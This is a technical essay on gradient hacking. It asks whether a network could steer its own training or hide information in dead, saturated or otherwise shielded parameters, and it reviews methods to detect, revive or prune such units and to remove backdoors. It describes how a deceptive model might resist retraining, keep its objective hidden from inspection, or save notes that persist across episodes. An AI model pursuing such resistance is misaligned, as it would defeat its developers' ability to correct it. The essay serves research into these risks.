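Researchers installed every backdoor described above by choosing the training examples. A network has much less control over its training. To hide information in shielded parameters, it would have to get gradient descent to write the information, cut off the gradient before later updates overwrote it, and retrieve it in response to some later input. No published experiment up to December 2026 shows a trained network doing this. All of these steps can happen by accident, however, and small examples show where it becomes hard to cause them deliberately.

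### What a forward pass controls

A forward pass computes activations and outputs. It can't set a weight, but it influences the update. Each weight's gradient is the product of an input activation, which the forward pass determines, and an error signal, which it partly determines. The forward pass also determines which rectified units are on, and so which of their incoming weights can change. It affects the error signal through the output too. When the loss is half the squared error, the error at the output is the output minus the target. The training program sets the target, the learning rate and the next batch.

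*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026), a post about whether a model could resist supervised fine-tuning, draws the same boundary. It assumes that a model trying to gradient hack can affect only tokens, output scores and activations, much as a person can act only through thoughts and movements.

Suppose a network is to store 0.5 in an outgoing weight v that starts at zero. With an activation of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, v would reach 0.5 if the output were too low by 1 (an error of −1) on fifty successive steps, each of which would add to the loss. As v grows, it raises the output, so another part of the network has to lower the output to keep the error at −1. The weights in that part also receive gradients, which reduce how much it lowers the output.

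A network can influence which weights change more than how they change. Developers can direct learning by masking parts of the backward pass, so that chosen data update only chosen weights. A network can direct it only through its activations, which must also produce its answers. Mixture-of-experts models come closest to having a built-in switch. A router could send certain tokens to one expert until the expert had learned something from them, and then stop sending it tokens. Load balancing works against this, because the bias rule described earlier raises an idle expert's score until it receives tokens again.

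Reinforcement learning gives a network more influence over its own training, because the network trains on text it has produced. Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) points out that a model can avoid an action it knows to be rewarding, so that training never reinforces it. Getting a chosen phrase reinforced is harder. If the phrase has no effect on the reward, the updates for and against it cancel on average, so the network would have to earn less reward when it omits the phrase.

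Suppose it writes the phrase in half of its attempts, always tries properly in those, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Without the phrase it tries with probability 0.75 and so succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. If separate scores determine the two choices, the simplest policy gradient gives

- for writing the phrase: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.05
- for trying without the phrase: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075

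At first, training discourages holding back effort more strongly than it encourages the phrase. The phrase may still become more common before the difference in effort disappears, but nothing in this process moves the phrase into weights that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

Ngo describes the same two pushes in general terms. Gradient descent changes both the parameters behind the decision to manipulate training and the parameters that the decision was meant to change, and eventually the manipulation stops. But if the decision rests on general reasoning and knowledge of the world, it may be robust enough that the targeted parameters move much further before the manipulation stops.

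### A unit that learns and then falls silent

A rectified unit can acquire information and then become shielded in a single large update. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are never negative. Earlier training has given it weights of 2 and 1, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 5. The next example has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and a target of 0. The pre-activation is 1 and the network outputs 5. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.05, the update is

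| Parameter | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight on x₂ | 1 | 25 | −0.25 |
| Bias | 0 | 25 | −1.25 |
| Outgoing weight | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |

The unit is now inactive on every input with x₁ = 0. If x₁ stays at 0 for the rest of training, the loss gradient for all four parameters stays at zero as long as earlier layers don't change the inputs. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, however, the pre-activation is 0.75 and the network outputs about 3.6. Gradient descent set the weight on x₁ and a later step froze it, but the weight can still affect the output when x₁ = 1.

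For this to happen, the feature x₁ had to appear in the data while the unit was learning its weight and then disappear, which could happen when developers move from broad pretraining to narrower fine-tuning. If x₁ had kept appearing, the unit would have kept firing and learning.

Silencing the unit reduced the loss because the unit's output was wrong on one example without x₁. This did not depend on whether its response to x₁ was useful, harmful or meaningless.

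A unit with many inputs may fall silent with even less change to its stored weights. Suppose a unit has 2,048 inputs, all of size about 1, and Adam moves each weight by 0.0003. On the example that caused the update, the changes all lower the pre-activation, by about 0.6 in total, which is enough to silence a unit that was only just firing. If the weights are typically about 0.02, each changes by only 1.5 per cent.

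To do this on purpose, a network would have to activate the chosen unit on an example without x₁ and produce a large enough error of the right sign. The same error reaches every other active unit that affects the output, so the gradient step could damage or silence those too. The network would also need to predict that x₁ would not return, even though the training program chooses the data.

An attacker who edits a pretrained model before someone else fine-tunes it can set up units by hand to store fine-tuning data. The change in a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its input, so a single update can copy an early fine-tuning example into the weights and also deactivate the unit, which keeps later updates from overwriting the example. The attacker later recovers the example from the weights. The attack requires numerically delicate settings, and there is no obvious way for training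 to reach them gradually.

### Growing confidence

Saturation is more likely to lower the loss, because a unit that already makes a correct decision can often reduce the loss further by making that decision more firmly. But the gradient shrinks as the unit saturates, which slows the approach. Suppose a sigmoid output has an input of 1, a weight that starts at zero and a correct answer that is always 1. With the usual logarithmic loss and a learning rate of 0.01, SGD takes about 15,000 steps to bring the pre-activation to 5, 2.2 million to reach 10, and 49 billion to reach 20. Adam is much faster, reaching 10 in roughly 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003.

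The incoming weights in this example grow without changing direction. More generally, a unit that saturates this way preserves a distinction between inputs that turn it on and inputs that turn it off. The training data determined that distinction, so the network had little control over what information was stored.

Under SGD, a saturated hidden sigmoid could stay on or off even after the training data no longer favours that state. It passes almost none of the error to its incoming weights, even when the network's answer is badly wrong, so those weights barely change. A confidently wrong output, by contrast, gets an error signal close to full size, which corrects it quickly.

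A network could speed up saturation by producing larger activations in earlier layers, since these push pre-activations further from zero. Those activations usually feed many units, so it is hard to saturate only one. The unit also has to be saturated on all of the training data, including examples the network has not yet encountered.

Ngo considers another way a recurrent network could use small gradients. Error signals fade as they pass back through many time steps, so training would reinforce the network's early reasoning less than its late reasoning. *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Ngo's earlier post, describes an agent whose goal implies taking some action at the end of an episode. If the agent works out the action just before taking it, training might reinforce the goal more strongly than if the agent works it out at the beginning and remembers only the action. Ngo is unsure whether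 this would work. Choosing when to reason would not protect any particular weights in an ordinary recurrent network, because the network uses the same weights at every time step and late errors still change them.

### Growing length

Gradient descent lengthens a normalized weight vector even though the added length does not lower the loss. A longer vector turns more slowly, but the steps that lengthen it also turn it, which makes it difficult to use growth to fix a direction in place.

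If the steps are mostly noise in a space with many dimensions, they are on average nearly perpendicular to the original vector as well as to the current one. The component along the original direction then stays about the same while the rest of the vector grows. Without weight decay, this gives

cosine of the angle turned ≈ old length / new length

A vector that has doubled in length this way points about 60 degrees from its original direction. When it is ten times its original length, SGD turns it 100 times more slowly, but by then it is 84 degrees from the original direction and has lost almost everything that direction encoded.

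The vector can keep its direction if the steps cancel, for example because noise repeatedly knocks it to one side and the loss turns it back. But then the loss is already maintaining the information, and the vector is in active use. A network could make the vector grow faster by producing larger errors, but those errors would also lengthen the other normalized vectors that receive them, and weight decay would later shorten them all.

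### Protecting the part that does the steering

Moving a larger body of information into shielded weights would take many coordinated updates. A network trained on separate batches keeps no memory of earlier batches except in its weights. The mechanism coordinating these updates would therefore have to be stored in the weights, infer from the current input how far the process had progressed, and change activations accordingly. If those changes affect the loss, the weights that implement the mechanism also receive gradients.

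Hubinger's 2019 post gives a reason a network might try. A developer might be able to inspect a model only once, after training. A deceptive model that predicted this could steer gradient descent toward a version that behaved the same way but contained no reasoning that would look deceptive on inspection. Hubinger proposed that the model could do this using the check described earlier, which makes it fail badly if its objective changes.

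*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) objects that if a smooth loss slopes upward as a parameter increases, it slopes downward as the parameter decreases, so gradient descent leaves the parameter unchanged only where the loss's derivative with respect to it is zero. If the network fails only after the parameter has moved some distance, that failure does not affect the gradient at the current value. The post reports that Hubinger no longer endorsed the example by November 2022.

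The objection rules out a sudden failure, but a penalty that grows smoothly with distance can still push a parameter back. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* considers both cases. If the failure has a sharp threshold, gradient descent keeps moving toward the threshold until a step crosses it, and then the model bounces back and forth. If the penalty is gradual, the parameter settles where the penalty balances the benefit of further change, and the model keeps failing in small ways.

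These small failures also weaken the mechanism over time. Suppose the task alone gives a parameter θ a slope of −1, and the network adds a penalty of (k/2)θ², with k = 10. Then θ settles at 0.1. If k is itself a trainable parameter, its gradient is θ²/2 = 0.005, and gradient descent lowers it. SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 halves k in about 58,000 steps, by which time θ has doubled. Because the protection fails, but slowly, Ngo's definition of gradient hacking requires only that the model influence training in the medium term. An effect that later disappears could still last until deployment, or until the model can misbehave in some other way.

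If the model reached perfect loss, as in Hubinger's reply, the task would put no pressure on θ, and the penalty would only have to counteract random drift. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Ngo doubts this case matters much, because developers can always set harder tasks and the real world is too complex for a model to predict perfectly.

One commenter proposed redundancy as a better form of protection under more than one of these posts. If two mechanisms can each make the model fail, disabling either one alone changes nothing, so the gradients for both should be close to zero. The comments on Leo Gao's EleutherAI post include a short argument against this. Let C(f₁, f₂) combine the outputs of two identical mechanisms, and suppose its derivatives with respect to both are zero whenever the outputs are equal. The derivative of C(x, x) with respect to x is the sum of those two derivatives,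 so it is also zero. C(x, x) must then be constant, and the pair has no effect on the network.

The commenter who proposed redundancy replied that the two mechanisms don't need a shared combining function. In an image classifier, for example, one could create a false detection of a cat's whiskers and the other a false detection of its eyes. Another gap, more important for hidden storage, is that the argument assumes the derivatives are zero for every value of x. If they are zero only for values that occur in training, C(x, x) is constant over that range but can vary outside it, as the output of a dead unit does.

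### Hiding places in the gradient-hacking debate

EleutherAI's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) comes close to describing dead units without naming them. Multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero easily protects the subnetwork from gradients, but the paper rejects this as useless because the subnetwork then can't affect anything during training. The group wanted to build a malicious subnetwork that would keep learning a second objective during training, so it needed gradients to flow through some of the protected parts. A subnetwork whose output is multiplied by zero could still hold information that only has to be read after training. That information would have to enter the weights before the multiplication began, and something would have to end the multiplication later.

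The group also considered a staircase function, which is flat except at its jumps, so a fine staircase passes on an approximate value but no gradient. They saw no obvious way for a network to learn such a function and keep it stable. The network's architecture may sometimes block gradients instead. For example, when a language model trained by reinforcement learning produces discrete tokens and reads them back, ordinary gradients cannot pass through them.

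Another suggestion was that a network could exploit rounding. Programs that train in FP16 often multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and reduce the factor if any gradient is too large to store. A network that produced a huge gradient in one place might force the factor down and make small gradients elsewhere round to zero. This would affect all sufficiently small gradients, not just those of a chosen weight. The effect also matters less in bfloat16, whose range is close to that of 32-bit numbers.

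Gao's follow-up, EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, treats the training objective and the hidden objective as two functions of the same parameters. It identifies confusions in the earlier picture of a network that worsens its outputs to create an incentive for gradient descent. In Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), Beren Millidge is more sceptical of gradient hacking in general, because gradient descent acts on every parameter that contributes to the loss, including those of the would-be hacker. That argument is strongest against machinery that must stay active during training and weaker against information that a dead unit already holds.

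The posts by Hubinger, Gao and Ngo do not discuss dead or saturated units as places to store information. The subject comes up briefly in the comments on *Challenge*, a post that asks readers to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none can exist. One commenter says they would look for a network that redirects the gradients by modifying attention weights or saturating ReLUs in response to its inputs, but gives no construction.

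*Challenge* requires training to bring the network back to its target after a small disturbance to the weights, which shielding alone cannot do. The same commenter offered a network with all weights and biases at zero, where no gradient reaches the weights, and a reply pointed out that this network would not return to zero if disturbed. Likewise, the loss does not erase a value stored in a dead unit, but nothing restores the value if weight decay or an accidental revival of the unit changes it.

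### Accidental and deliberate shielding

Ordinary training produces dead units, saturated gates and long weight vectors without any reasoning by the network. Shielding information from gradient updates would be deliberate only if it happened because the network represented some effect of its behaviour on later training and acted on that representation. An experimenter could test for this by changing which facts about its training a model has learned. If equally capable models shield the same information whether or not they have learned those facts, learning them does not explain the shielding.

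Ngo's definition also requires the model to influence the course of training by using knowledge about the possible courses, knowledge that the training algorithm does not use. Ngo still doubts that gradient hacking is a natural category, because people who reason about their goals, knowing that their conclusions will shape those goals later, would count as doing something similar.

In the comments on *Gradient hacking*, Adam Shimi suggests that training might happen to find a network that resists change, perhaps by reinforcing slightly deceptive behaviour that improves performance. Another commenter thinks it more likely that a generally capable model would work out the strategy while running, without training having selected for it specifically. A third imagines something closer to cancer, in which parts of a network come to exploit the training process without any overall goal.

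Old information could also persist in silent units simply because it was there when they fell silent, since later training overwrites information in active weights more readily than in silent ones. Finding such a remnant would show that information can survive in shielded weights, but it would not be evidence that the network had stored it there itself.

A network that can save notes has a much easier option than any of these, because the loss gradient does not change a saved file and the network can read the file whenever it has access. Hubinger suggests that a model able to write and read lasting state could record a commitment and then follow it. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* adds that messages that persist between episodes could make later versions of an agent more likely to manipulate training.

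### Evidence from hand-built networks

People can build networks with properties that nobody has seen training produce. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which a comment on *Gradient hacking* links to, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can be built so that gradient descent does not change them. Their result is about an outside designer who can set the weights directly, which a network's forward pass cannot do.

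*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses developers' failures to make models that resist fine-tuning as evidence about whether networks could resist it themselves. A method called TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks and directly optimizes a model's weights so that its safety behaviour survives them, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning can still consistently undo the protection. Developers can make any change to representations that a network could make, and can also alter the weights and the training process. The post concludes that a model of roughly human ability would find it hard to resist supervised fine-tuning if developers with these advantages cannot make one that does.

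TAR's failure is good evidence about fine-tuning that directly targets the protected behaviour, which is the case the post addresses. Hidden storage is easier in one respect, because the information only has to survive training that does not activate it. TAR's failure therefore provides little evidence about a value stored in a dead unit that the fine-tuning data never activate.

One commenter on the post argued that a model could influence its own training during reinforcement learning and create a backdoor that supervised fine-tuning would struggle to remove without the trigger. Another replied that this would be exploration hacking, in which a model affects training through which actions it tries, and that a single attempt to elicit it had not worked very well.

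The digit-classifier experiment described earlier is the closest reported attempt to protect learned behaviour with zero gradients. A person rather than the network designed the protection, and it failed. The commenter gave no accuracy figures and did not report whether any units had become dead or saturated.

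## Finding, reviving and removing shielded parameters

Researchers can look for shielded parameters using the activations, gradients and attention weights that training already produces. Each measurement describes the network on only one dataset, so a unit that is silent on that dataset may fire on another. Most methods for reviving or removing silent units have the same limit.

### Firing rates

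The simplest measurement is how often each rectified unit has a positive output on a dataset. A count of zero only puts an upper limit on the unit's firing rate. If a unit never fires on N independent tokens, its true rate is probably below 3/N, because a unit with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of never firing on them. For the sample that Voita and colleagues ran through OPT, the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which still allows about 27,000 firings over OPT's training data. The limit is looser in practice, because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and it does not apply to other kinds of text.

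Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of a unit's output instead:

dormancy score = average |output| of the unit / average of this quantity over the layer

A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. A unit with a score of 0.02 counts as dormant at τ = 0.1, although it still fires and has a gradient. The same score could come from a constant weak output or from an output 1,000 times larger on one input in a thousand. A unit that detects a rare trigger can therefore look dormant even when the sample contains the trigger. At τ = 0, only units that are silent on the whole sample count as dormant.

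For small networks, a solver can prove that a unit is silent over a whole range of inputs. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes each rectified unit with linear constraints and a variable that is 1 if the unit fires and 0 otherwise. The solver can then find the unit's highest possible pre-activation. For the dead unit in the worked example (w = 2, b = −3, v = 5), the maximum is −1 over inputs from 0 to 1, so the unit never fires there. Over inputs from 0 to 2, the maximum is 1, so the unit can fire. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of units, so the method does not scale to a large language model.

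### Gradient size

In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the output in the dormancy score with the size of the unit's gradient and call the result GraMa. It takes little compute, because backpropagation already produces the gradients, and it handles cases where a unit's output is misleading. A sigmoid stuck near 1 has a large output but almost no gradient for its incoming weights, while a leaky ReLU with a small output may still be learning. Normalization and skip connections also weaken the link between a unit's output and its ability to learn.

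The program should measure the gradient at the pre-activation or the weights, because a dead unit can still have a large gradient at its output. In the worked example, the slope of the loss with respect to the dead unit's output is 5e. It becomes zero only at the pre-activation, after multiplication by the slope of the ReLU. GraMa's published formula refers to the activation, but the proof that dead units score zero relies on the ReLU's slope.

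The program should also average the absolute values of the per-example gradients, because gradients of opposite sign would otherwise cancel and make an active weight look shielded. Even then, the gradients of individual weights do not reveal free directions that involve several weights, such as the length of a vector before it is normalized.

### Attention entropy

Low attention entropy usually indicates weak gradients only for a head's query and key weights. Averaging the entropy over many tokens can hide the few tokens on which those weights still learn.

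Entropy is also an unreliable guide to whether a head matters. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On average, they could zero the outputs of more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The size of a head's output relative to its layer's average was the best score, ranking first for eight models. Scores based on attention weights alone missed heads that spread their attention over tokens with near-zero values.

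The silenced heads differed between inputs, so the 12 per cent is not a fixed group that a developer could delete. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of silencing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head with near-zero output may not be shielded, because its value weights can still receive a gradient.

### ReDo and the Atari experiments

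Sokar and colleagues developed ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", for reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, the training program

1. computes the dormancy score of every unit
2. redraws the incoming weights of each dormant unit from the distribution used at initialization
3. sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero keeps the new incoming weights from changing the network's output. Suppose the program recycles the dead unit in the worked example and sets w to 0.8, b to 0 and v to 0. At x = 1, the unit now outputs 0.8, but the network still outputs 0. If the network's output is too low by 1, the gradient of v is −0.8, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises v to 0.08. From the next step on, w and b have gradients too.

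Recycling also erases the unit's learned weights. At x = 2, the network output 5 before recycling and outputs 0 immediately after. With τ = 0, ReDo leaves the output unchanged on the inputs used to compute the score, but it can change the output on any other input.

Sokar and colleagues studied DQN, an agent that learns to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. Its share of dormant units rose throughout training, and units that became dormant generally stayed dormant. Deleting them did not affect the agent's performance. The main cause seems to be the agent's constantly changing learning targets. In a test on CIFAR-10, the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the researchers shuffled them. Training a language model on fixed text may therefore produce fewer dormant units than these agents have.

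More gradient updates per step of play also increased dormancy. Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on 17 games, with five runs per game, at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 updates per step. Performance collapsed at the higher rates without ReDo, but agents that used ReDo with τ = 0.1 benefited from the additional updates. ReDo also outperformed weight decay and periodic resets of a whole layer. Recycling random units or the most active ones, instead of dormant ones, made performance collapse.

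### Continual backpropagation

A network can lose its ability to learn new tasks, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two classes of photographs. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model or worse.

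Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of recycling to every training step. For each unit, the program keeps a running estimate of its usefulness:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

where h is the unit's output and v₁, v₂ and so on are its outgoing weights. The program regularly replaces the unit with the lowest u, again with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. A new unit starts with u = 0, so the program exempts it from replacement for a set number of steps. In one experiment, this period was 1,000 steps and the program replaced about one unit in 200 steps in a layer of 512.

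When a unit dies, its u falls to 0.7 per cent of its previous value within 500 steps, so the unit is soon among the next to be replaced. At one replacement per 200 steps, clearing 100 dead units from that layer would take about 20,000 steps, so a value stored in a dead unit would not last long.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues gradually increased the number of classes in an image-recognition task from five to 100. The standard network ended up 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap and left almost no dead units. A simulated walking ant trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode. Continual backpropagation with a small L2 penalty kept it improving throughout training.

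These results do not show that dormant units cause the loss of plasticity. On the photograph tasks, an L2 penalty alone also preserved plasticity for at least 5,000 tasks. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much.

### Newer ways to choose units

Liu, Wu and colleagues kept ReDo's recycling step but used GraMa to select the units. They tested this version, ReGraMa, on simulated robots controlled by a network with skip connections and normalization. ReGraMa improved performance on all four tasks, whereas ReDo did poorly and reduced the performance of a network twice the size. In simpler networks with sigmoid or tanh units, ReDo sometimes did worse than no recycling at all. ReGraMa did better, although the share of inactive tanh units still rose.

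The ReSiN method recycles a unit only if both its activation and its gradient are near zero, according to *PRIME* (2026), which applies a related idea to groups of drones. This rule protects more working units but would not recycle a sigmoid unit stuck near 1. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) introduces KNIFE for agents that learn together, and this method also works on individual units.

Resetting larger parts of a network is riskier. *AltNet* notes that performance drops sharply even with a method that keeps several networks and resets one at a time, because the newly reset network can still choose actions.

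### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. An encoder computes a score for each of many features, called latents, and keeps only the k highest. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of the directions assigned to those k latents. A latent that is never in the top k receives no gradient.

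Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in their tests. They added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to rebuild whatever the live ones missed. If x̂ is the reconstruction from the live latents, the training program

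1. computes the error e = x − x̂
2. selects the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them
3. uses these latents to produce an estimate ê of the error
4. adds ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the ordinary loss ‖x − x̂‖².

The extra term gives the selected latents a gradient toward directions that the autoencoder still lacks. It adds about 10 per cent to the computation. Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights. With both measures, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

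Resampling replaces dead latents directly. For each dead latent, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) picks a random input, points the latent's decoder weights along the reconstruction error for that input, sets the encoder weights to a tenth of the same vector and resets the bias to zero. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) instead trains each dead latent to reconstruct the input in the current batch that excites it most. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the auxiliary loss to a related tool, transcoders whose features are spread across several layers.

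*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that, even with the auxiliary loss, dead latents became more common when very few latents could be active at once. Many of these dead latents still fired, but too rarely for the test to count them as alive.

All these methods overwrite the latent's old weights, so they would also destroy information stored there. Developers could in principle apply a similar auxiliary loss to dead units in a language model.

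### Pruning silent units

Pruning deletes a unit and all its weights. If the unit outputs zero on every input in a dataset, deleting it doesn't change the network's outputs on that dataset. In the worked example, deleting the unit doesn't change the output for x between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 the output falls from 5 to 0.

If a silent unit is hidden storage, pruning is meant to cause this change at x = 2. But a silent unit can also hold useful knowledge. Some live units in OPT respond to a single word, so pruning units that are silent on a sample without that word could damage the model's handling of it. A benchmark of common text would not reveal the damage.

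*Fine-Pruning*, the 2018 paper on backdoored image and speech networks discussed earlier, uses pruning as a defence. Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through each network and deleted units from the last convolutional layer, starting with those that had the lowest average activation. When they stopped after a 4 per cent loss of accuracy, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for spoken digits and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs. The backdoors failed only after the defence removed 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's units.

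An attacker who expects this defence can defeat it. Liu and colleagues first pruned the dormant units and trained the backdoor into the remaining ones. They then restored the pruned units as decoys, with lower biases to keep them inactive. The defence removed these decoys first. Reducing the backdoor's success rate on spoken digits to 13 per cent lowered the network's accuracy by 55 per cent.

Fine-pruning therefore follows pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning can remove units that only the backdoor uses, and fine-tuning can change the weights of units that the backdoor shares with the normal task.

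| Task | Backdoor's units | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Separate | 100% → 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | Separate | 77% → 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | Separate | 99% → 29% | 84.9% → 87.3% |
| Faces | Shared | 100% → 0% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Spoken digits | Shared | 78% → 0% | 98.8% → 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 90% → 37% | 82.0% → 87.4% |

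Adding pruning to fine-tuning made the most difference for the traffic-sign backdoor with separate units, which fine-tuning alone had left almost intact.

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with rectified units. They point out that a backdoor could also work by suppressing units that clean inputs activate, or by making shared units fire more strongly. In those cases, low activation on clean data is a poor way to find the backdoor. Later defences select units by other criteria, such as magnitude in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024).

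### Rewriting free directions in a standard form

When several settings of the weights compute the same function, a program can replace them all with one standard setting. For a scale-invariant vector w, the simplest choice is unit length:

w → w/‖w‖

Dividing a vector by its length turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8), so the original length is lost. The network's output stays the same on every input, apart from small effects of ε and rounding. If batch normalization uses stored means and standard deviations, the program must divide those by the old length too.

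Rewriting a vector does affect its further training. Reducing its length from 5 to 1 makes the effective learning rate 25 times higher for SGD and about 5 times higher for Adam. To keep the original effective rate, developers can divide the vector's learning rate by that factor and multiply its weight decay λ by the same factor. Under plain SGD, the vector then follows the same path at a fifth of the size.

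Other free directions can also be put in a standard form. A program can set redundant key biases to zero and sort hidden units by a fixed rule. For a rectified unit, it can divide the incoming weights and bias by their joint length and multiply the outgoing weights by that length. With w = 2, b = −1 and v = 5, the length is √5, so the new values are about 0.89, −0.45 and 11.2. The unit still contributes 10x − 5 whenever it is active.

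Rewriting preserves the network's output on every input, so it removes only information that does not affect the output, such as the watermarks described earlier. It also preserves any effect a dead unit has on the output for new inputs.

### Distillation into a new network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts from random weights, and the teacher affects the student only through those outputs. If the teacher contains the dead unit in the worked example and the distillation inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the value of v cannot affect the student. If the inputs extended to 2, the student could learn the unit's response.

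Training the original network to produce the same outputs doesn't have this effect. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized one to match the English-only model's outputs, and both came to match them closely. When the researchers fine-tuned these two models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the randomly initialized one, which learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something useful for Korean. The researchers did not test whether this information was in shielded parameters.

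Full distillation requires training a network from scratch. As a cheaper alternative, Lee and colleagues damage the old weights and then repair the network by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random weights

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues had suggested adding noise before fine-tuning for the same reason. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

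A weaker setting might leave traces in a dead unit. With α = 0.8 and the noise ignored, the worked example's weights shrink to w = 0.4, b = −0.6 and v = 1, so the network outputs 0.2 instead of 5 at x = 2. If the unit stays inactive throughout the repair, the loss gradient won't remove the remaining traces.

A student also inherits its teacher's weaknesses. In the arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues, one method for suppressing multiplication and division left the teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for another method. The student distilled from the weaker teacher was also less resistant to relearning the suppressed operations.

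A student model can acquire a teacher's preference from outputs that seem unrelated to it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models to favour a particular animal and had them generate sequences of numbers. Other models trained on those numbers often developed the same preference. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 per cent of training runs gave the animal a higher probability than any control run did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. The students had already been pretrained, so the experiment did not directly test distillation into a new network. The preference also affected the teachers' numbers, whereas a unit that is silent on every distillation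 input has no effect on the teacher's outputs.
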